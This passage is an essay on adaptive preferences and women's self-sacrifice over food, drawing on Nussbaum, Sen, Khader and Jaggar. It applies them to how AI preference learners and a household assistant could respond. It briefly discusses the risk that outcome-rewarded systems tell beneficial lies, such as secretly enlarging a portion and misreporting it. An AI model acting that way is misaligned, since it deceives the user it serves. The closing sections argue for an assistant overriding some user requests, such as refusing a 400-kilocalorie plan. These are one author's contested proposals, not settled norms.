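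Baber applies this to Jayamma, who didn't protest about her wages at the brick kiln. Baber thinks Jayamma would most like a better job without frustration, then her present job without frustration, and last her present job with frustration. Since she can't get a better job, it makes sense for her not to dwell on wanting one. Baber objects that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what she believed her rights were, so the claim that she had no concept of them is speculation. If welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences, Jayamma is still badly off, because she would prefer a better job and doesn't have one.

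Baber's account explains the frightened wife well, and it also fits the women in Madhya Pradesh who took private jobs once they controlled their wages fairly well. It is less helpful for inferring welfare from behaviour, because Baber herself says that the choices of ignorant or misinformed people don't reveal their preferences. If the wife who defends the custom would still choose the small plate with full information and no penalty, Baber's theory implies that the small plate is better for her. Sen would disagree, and no further evidence about what the wife would choose could settle the matter.

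According to Enoch, Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences by denying that a person deciding what to do should give her own preferences less weight merely because they are adaptive. Enoch agrees that adapting can be useful, and that a person who doesn't know her preference is adaptive will naturally treat it like any other. The wife may have good reason to act on her preference, but a charity needs to know whether that preference is good evidence of what would benefit her.

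### Using the concept without disrespect

Terlazzo worries that dismissing a preference as adaptive may also mean dismissing the person as a moral agent. She distinguishes two kinds of respect. Primary recognition respect requires letting people live by their own convictions, so forcing the nun to eat would violate it. Secondary recognition respect requires more, and a government could fail to show it without coercing anyone. If an official list of goods implied that the nun's convictions had no value, she would still be free to fast but could reasonably feel that the state looked down on her way of life.

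Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account shows the first kind of respect but not the second. Her objection is strongest where people disagree about what makes a life good. It is weaker where a judgement concerns how someone has been treated, a point Enoch makes in defence of his own test. When he says a woman's choice is not fully autonomous, he is criticising the situation that shaped it, not denying that she is an agent in the fullest sense. He says Terlazzo's later article, from 2016, moves in a similar direction because it evaluates the options people had when a preference formed, rather than the preference itself.

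Khader's related complaint is that calling people nonautonomous locates the problem in their attitudes rather than in their deprivation. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that a judgement can be insulting or useless in practice and still be true. This is correct, but an aid worker still has reason to be careful about voicing such a judgement, particularly to the woman concerned.

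### What an observer or a machine could find out

Facts about a person's options matter most for the capability test and for Khader's and Enoch's tests, because without them a forced choice looks like an adapted preference. Khader's and Nussbaum's tests also need a theory of the good, though Khader's theory is deliberately minimal, and Enoch's needs a theory of justice. The endorsement and answerability tests depend on an honest conversation instead of a theory of the good or of justice.

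A system that has only records of meals can't apply any of the tests. With measurements of weight and household food supplies, it could partly apply the capability test by identifying a woman who is underfed although there is enough food in the house, but these data wouldn't show what would happen if she took more. A chatbot could give her information, ask whether she still accepted the arrangement, and raise objections to see whether she responded to them. But it would have to establish that nobody near her was reading the conversation, and it could mistake a fluent repetition of the custom for a considered view.

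An observer can learn from a person's life history what caused their choice, but Enoch warns that this will often be very difficult and that the inquiry itself may be morally unacceptable. For example, few wives would want a stranger to ask whether they really chose their marriage.

Comparing whole villages is less intrusive. Suppose that 95 of every 100 wives eat last where the custom exists, and 10 of every 100 do so in otherwise similar villages without it. If the custom never discourages a wife from eating last, then 85 of the 95, or about 89 per cent, would not have eaten last without it. That would be good evidence against treating eating last in that village as generally a free choice. But the comparison doesn't identify the ten wives who would have eaten last anyway, and a woman whose meals a charity proposes to change might be one of them.

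## How to help without overriding commitments

A charity usually has to act without knowing whether a wife's sacrifice is a genuine commitment. It could try to expand what every wife is able to do and let each decide what she does. Nussbaum, Sen and Khader all favour some version of this, but they disagree about who should set the goals.

### Securing the opportunity

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, argues that governments should aim at capabilities and let adults choose their own functionings. She uses Sen's contrast between fasting and starving. A policy that made everyone eat would treat the person fasting and the person starving alike, whereas making food available to both would end the starvation without stopping the fast. The nun could go on fasting, and the accountant would be offered good care for her son, which she could accept or turn down.

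Economists often value a set of options by the best use a person can make of it. By that measure, a nun who would fast anyway gains nothing from a full pantry. Nussbaum thinks the nun does gain something, because the freedom to choose has value in itself.

The frightened wife is a harder case, because a full pot doesn't help her if her in-laws will punish her for eating from it. Nussbaum deals with this by distinguishing internal capabilities from combined ones. Internal capabilities are a person's own developed traits and abilities, such as skills, health and self-confidence. Combined capabilities also include the social, political and economic conditions that let her actually choose. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* gives the example of women who have only a nominal right to political participation because they may face violence if they leave the house. By the same reasoning,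 the wife has no capability to be well nourished until somebody deals with the threat, which might take a police force that answers her calls, an income of her own or a place to go.

Letting people choose their own functionings is therefore compatible with a good deal of intervention in the family. Nussbaum says that gender justice requires limits on men's freedom, and cites laws against marital rape, which many men resented as a loss of liberty.

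Nussbaum's approach makes success hard to verify. She admits that in practice we mostly infer a capability from the functioning. If wives begin to fill their plates after a reform, they are evidently free to do so. But a wife who still eats little may be free to eat more and not want to, or she may still face the threat.

Another drawback is that some women will stay anaemic. The philosopher Richard Arneson would let governments push people towards healthy lives directly, but Nussbaum and Sen reject this because they value choice. So if the wife who defends the custom still eats last once the threat has gone, Nussbaum would let her, but would also want her to have the education and confidence to consider living differently.

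She makes exceptions. Governments may require some functionings of children, such as attending school, because their capabilities as adults depend on these functionings. The same argument presumably covers feeding daughters properly. A government also may not offer people the option of being humiliated, even if some would accept it in return for a small payment.

### Who sets the goals

Nussbaum wants every society to guarantee a minimum level of ten central capabilities, including adequate nourishment and safety from domestic violence. Sen has refused to endorse a list. According to Nussbaum, this is because he thinks people should settle such matters for themselves through democratic deliberation.

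A charity that followed Sen would help women take part in discussions about food, wages and water, rather than set its own target for wives' portions. It would expect those discussions to change what the women ask for. Sen's approach doesn't require accepting whatever people choose now. A summary of it by the ODI, a British development institute, includes "what people would choose, given the choice" among the things to consider in an assessment. For example, a village meeting could discuss how wives would want to eat if nobody expected them to eat last.

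Nussbaum objects that a society can't promote freedom in general, because one person's freedom often limits another's, so someone has to decide which freedoms matter most. A large landowner's freedom to keep his estate obstructs land reform, and a husband's freedom to control the food limits his wife's freedom to eat. Nussbaum also finds Sen inconsistent, because he writes about health and education as though no society could reasonably neglect them.

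The women with most to gain from public reasoning may be the least able to take part in it. A daughter-in-law may not be able to speak freely at a meeting with her mother-in-law sitting beside her. India has reserved a third of village council seats for women, which Nussbaum thinks the capabilities approach strongly supports, but a reserved seat is of limited use to a woman who has to vote as her husband tells her.

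The two are closer on food than this dispute suggests, since both regard nourishment as basic. Nussbaum also leaves the details to each country's citizens and courts, and she treats her list as a basis for persuasion. She would allow sanctions or force only in response to certain very grave crimes.

### Deliberating with the people concerned

Khader focuses less on national principles than on what happens when an aid worker meets the people she wants to help. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her method as deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it starts from the idea that some lives go better than others, and deliberative because outsiders and the people concerned work out together what a better life would be and how to reach it.

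An aid worker in the village might begin by assuming only that constant exhaustion is bad for anyone. She would ask the wives when they feel most tired, what happens when one of them eats more, and what they would change first. They might ask for a nearer well before asking for larger portions.

Khader thinks deprived people usually still want what is good for them in some parts of life. They undervalue themselves in some respects but resist in others, as Jayamma did when she defended her bodily integrity. An aid worker can build on that resistance.

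*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports this approach but argues that "adaptive preferences" covers several states, and that the differences matter for how outsiders intervene. For example, a wife who takes a small plate because she believes women need less food than men could benefit from information, while one who takes it because she is threatened needs safety. A wife who values serving others may need neither.

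Critics call such interventions paternalistic. Khader replies that the people concerned help to choose both the aim and the means. Her reply works only if they want to flourish, and she admits that some don't and that this is a problem for her theory. For those who don't, the reviewer suggests considering the harm their preferences do to others. The wife who defends the custom, for example, is teaching her daughters to eat last, so outsiders have reason to protect the daughters whether or not her own preference is genuine.

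Deliberation is slow and can't remove every danger. The review discusses a woman whose husband becomes more violent as she earns more. Khader concludes that income isn't empowerment unless it improves a woman's life. The reviewer objects that this makes what counts as progress depend on a violent man's reactions, and that the woman should have both the income and protection. The reviewer is right about the goal, but a charity that can provide only the income this year still has to consider how the husband is likely to react.

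### Whether outsiders misplace the blame

In August 2002 an Islamic court in northern Nigeria sentenced Amina Lawal, a divorced woman, to death by stoning for having a baby outside marriage. Many thousands of people around the world signed an electronic petition to save her. *Saving Amina* (Jaggar, 2005) recounts how Ayesha Imam and Sindi Medar-Gould, who represented two Nigerian organisations supporting Lawal, then asked people to stop. The petition wrongly claimed that the execution was imminent, and they said such campaigns put Lawal in more danger.

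Jaggar's main objection is that the work of Nussbaum and the political philosopher Susan Okin encourages Western readers to blame poor women's suffering on local culture and overlook their own countries' part in it. When she wrote, the United States and the European Union were spending $350 billion a year on farm subsidies, six times what they spent on aid. Small farmers in poor countries, many of them women, couldn't compete with the subsidised food. Cuts in social services, which international lenders often required, left women to make up the difference with unpaid work. She adds that colonial rule and foreign support for conservative governments helped shape some of the traditions Western critics now condemn.

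She also complains that Nussbaum and Okin raise the possibility of adaptive preferences only when women disagree with them, which makes it easy to dismiss what those women think.

Jaggar anticipates the reply that nobody can write about everything and that injustice within families is worth writing about. She accepts that philosophers may sometimes concentrate on local customs, but not that they should write as if those customs developed in isolation. Her larger concession is that only unjust tradition seems to explain why women and girls in families headed by men often get less of the food and medical care available, as with the woman who eats what remains in the pot.

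Both causes may affect the same household. Suppose a wife and husband need 5 units of food each but have only 7 between them, and she takes 2.5. An equal division would raise her share to 3.5. If the charity instead raised the total to 10 and the couple kept the old proportions, she would get about 3.6. Either remedy alone leaves her well short of 5, so the charity has to consider both how much food the household gets and how the couple divides it.

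### Steps for a preference learner

A preference learner should record welfare and agency separately. If a mother goes hungry so that her son can finish school, one entry should show that she achieved her goal and another that she lost weight. If the system scored these as +3 and −3 and stored only the sum, her record would look the same as that of a woman to whom nothing had happened.

The welfare entry should rest on evidence that doesn't depend on how much a woman is willing to claim. Weight, a blood test for anaemia, recent illness, and hours of work and sleep are more useful than a record of meals. Time use matters because a job can improve her meals but leave her less time to rest. Collecting this data is intrusive, so she should be free to refuse. If she does, the system should record her welfare as unknown, not satisfactory.

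The system should ask her questions in private, and ask about her own welfare separately from her family's. On a shared phone, it can begin with questions that would do no harm if someone else read them. Privacy won't remove her sense of duty, so a private answer is better evidence than a public one, but it isn't conclusive.

Choices alone can't identify motives, so the system should keep several explanations open and prefer actions acceptable under most of them. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, contrasts theories on which a woman who accepts abuse is irrational, lacks autonomy or isn't acting in line with her identity with theories on which acceptance can be a sound response to the alternatives she has. A system without information about her alternatives should allow for both kinds of explanation.

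Jaggar's complaint suggests a further rule, that the same checks should apply to everyone. A system that checks whether an Indian wife's sacrifice is really her own, but never checks an American accountant's, has a built-in prejudice.

Where the system distributes something, it should guarantee each person a minimum, however little they claim. Nussbaum's threshold has this form, and people who need more help to reach it get more. In the example of the couple whose software divided ten units by their claims, a minimum of 4 would take effect in the fourth month. The wife's share would then stay at 4 even if she claimed less. She could still give food away, but doing so wouldn't reduce her next delivery. The drawback is that her husband could never receive more than 6. If a household has too little to give everyone the minimum, the charity must find more food or decide who goes short.

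Finally, the system should offer changes that a person can try and then give up, such as a month of meals at a clinic, and it should ask again later. Asking every evening would pressure people, but if the system never asked again, it would be treating one answer as permanent. Some women will decline every offer, as *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* would lead us to expect, and the minimum should remain available to them.

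### What recent proposals have tested

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers whose preferences an AI developer should learn most carefully when it can afford human answers to only some questions and lets an AI simulator guess the rest. The method collects more answers from people whom the simulator predicts badly and from any group the developer chooses to favour. With human answers to 20 per cent of the questions, the trained models closed 75 to 86 per cent of the average gap in predictive quality between training on simulated answers alone and training on true answers alone.

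These training experiments used written profiles with synthetic preferences. The researchers also tested the choice of questions on opinion-survey data, and in a small study thirteen people ranked how well the models' replies suited the profiles. They did not ask whether anyone's life went better. "Welfare" in the paper is a measure of how accurately the training data represent people's preferences, so a wife who always asks for the smallest portion would count as perfectly served once the system predicted that request perfectly. The method could help a woman whom a learner ignores, but not one whose small claims the learner takes at face value.

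It does show that favouring one group lowers data quality for others. Doubling the weight on a designated tenth of the profiles raised the quality of their data by 9 to 10 percentage points. But more than a third of the human answers went to those profiles, and quality fell on average and among the worst-predicted tenth.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) come closer to the problem of sacrifice. They also object that preferences don't distinguish a person's values from social pressure. They propose "thick" models of value, which would represent people's reasons and distinguish changes of mind that a person would endorse on reflection from those caused by outside pressure. They describe these models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

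Even a working model of this kind might misjudge the wife who defends the custom. Edelman and colleagues want it to recognise values that most people would accept as legitimate, such as love and responsibility, and people justify the custom in those terms. The model would also need information about whether she had a fair chance to refuse the responsibility.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that every AI system should meet a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differing values above that. Their position paper draws on other people's research and doesn't test a system built this way. The floor doesn't include a minimum level of welfare for the user. Because the user's goal determines what counts as competence, an assistant that efficiently helped a wife plan tiny meals for herself might meet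 it.

Kazeev and Phan's discussion of honesty is more useful. They warn that a system rewarded for good outcomes will discover beneficial lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that the patient keeps taking it. An assistant that secretly enlarged the wife's portion and misreported its size would be telling the same kind of lie. They would let a system choose its emphasis and timing, as a tactful doctor does, but never state something false.

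### Following, overriding or offering

Even with these precautions, a system must often act before it knows why someone is making a sacrifice. Let p be the probability that the person's choice is subordinated, and assume for simplicity that the choice is a genuine commitment if it is not subordinated. The system can follow the choice, override it, or make them a private, reversible offer. The losses below are invented.

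| Course of action | Loss if subordinated | Loss if genuine | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Override it | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6p |
| Make a private, reversible offer | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2p |

The offer is better than following when p > 1/8 (1 + 2p < 10p) and better than overriding when p < 7/8 (1 + 2p < 8 − 6p). It is therefore the best option over three quarters of the possible range of p, and a system doesn't need a precise estimate of p to choose it. Without the offer, the system would have to switch from following to overriding at p = 1/2, where a small error in the estimate could reverse its decision.

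An offer can also put her in danger. If there is a 10 per cent chance that her in-laws find out, and they would then do her a harm of 20, the expected loss from the offer rises by 2. The next table adds an expected loss of this kind to the offer whether or not the choice is subordinated.

| Added cost of retaliation | Offer is best for p between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 and 7/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 and 3/4 |
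| 2 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| 3 | No range; all three tie at 1/2 |

With these numbers, a 15 per cent chance of discovery is enough to remove the whole advantage of the offer, so better privacy is worth at least as much as a better estimate of p.

However, overriding her choice is less safe than it looks in the table. In-laws who would punish a secret meal would probably also punish an open change in the household's food. If the punishment is the same for both, the upper limit stays at 7/8 and only the lower limit rises. The danger of retaliation is then a reason to leave her choice alone until she is safer, as Lawal's Nigerian supporters might have predicted.

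The conclusions near the ends of the range depend heavily on the invented losses. In the invented village where 95 of every 100 wives eat last, p is about 0.89. With no retaliation, the expected loss is then 2.6 for overriding and 2.8 for the offer, so overriding all 95 wives, including the ten who would eat last anyway, comes out slightly better. If the loss from overriding a subordinated choice were 3 instead of 2, the offer would be better at every p below 1. No data could show which figure is right, because the answer depends on how bad we think it is to overrule someone for her own good.

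Her response to the offer is evidence for the next decision. Suppose p, the probability that her choice is subordinated, starts at 1/2, and a woman would accept a private meal 60 per cent of the time if her choice were subordinated and 10 per cent of the time if it were genuine. One refusal lowers p to 0.31, a second to 0.16 and a third to 0.08, at which point the system should follow her choice. This calculation treats the refusals as independent evidence. But a woman who refuses once because she doesn't trust the promise of secrecy will refuse again for the same reason, so her later refusals should count for much less.

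### Planning meals that leave her the least

A wife might ask a household assistant, on a phone she shares with her husband, to plan a week's meals within the family's budget. She wants full portions for him, his parents and the two children, and as little as possible for herself. If the usual shopping provides 10,600 kilocalories a day and the other five need 9,300, she is left with 1,300, but she needs about 2,200.

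The assistant should first tell her, plainly and without reproach, that this plan leaves one adult about 900 kilocalories short every day and that following it for weeks could make her tired and ill. Then it should look for a way to remove the shortage. If replacing some of the meat with lentils would feed all six people for the same money, it could say, "There is a version of this that gives everyone enough. Would you like to see it?" Her in-laws could read that message without learning anything she might want to hide.

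If she was eating less only so the others could eat, she can accept the second plan without giving up anything she cares about. If she still wants the smallest portion, the shortage can't be the whole explanation. She may be fasting or following the custom, or her father-in-law may insist on meat. The assistant should ask whether anyone in the family is pregnant, ill or fasting, because that affects how much they need and is an ordinary question before planning meals. It should not ask on a shared phone whether she is afraid of someone.

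The assistant can mention, as it might to any user, that she can ask about health or family matters from an account nobody else uses. If she does, and confirms that she is alone, it could ask how she would divide the food if nobody else minded. If she says her in-laws would punish her for eating more, it should treat this as possible, tell her what help exists nearby, and let her decide whether to use it. It should be truthful about what it stores and should not raise the matter with her husband.

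She decides what she eats. If she still wants the first plan after hearing about the shortfall, the assistant should write it accurately, perhaps adding cheap foods rich in iron. But if the plan left her only 400 kilocalories a day, the assistant should decline to write her part of it and urge her to see a doctor. Declining would not take the decision from her, because she could still cook as she liked.

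The mother's authority over her own meals doesn't extend to her daughter's. If she asked for the girl to eat last too, the assistant should keep the girl's portion full and explain why.

Afterwards, the assistant should record that she asked for the smallest portion on a shared phone, in a week when food was short, and didn't give her reasons. It should not record that she prefers small meals. A separate entry should note that her planned intake was 900 kilocalories below her needs. Neither entry should affect the plans the assistant suggests to other wives. The following week, the assistant should start from six full portions again and let her change her own. If a full portion beside her name would cause trouble at home, the assistant can leave out the names and list only how much to cook.
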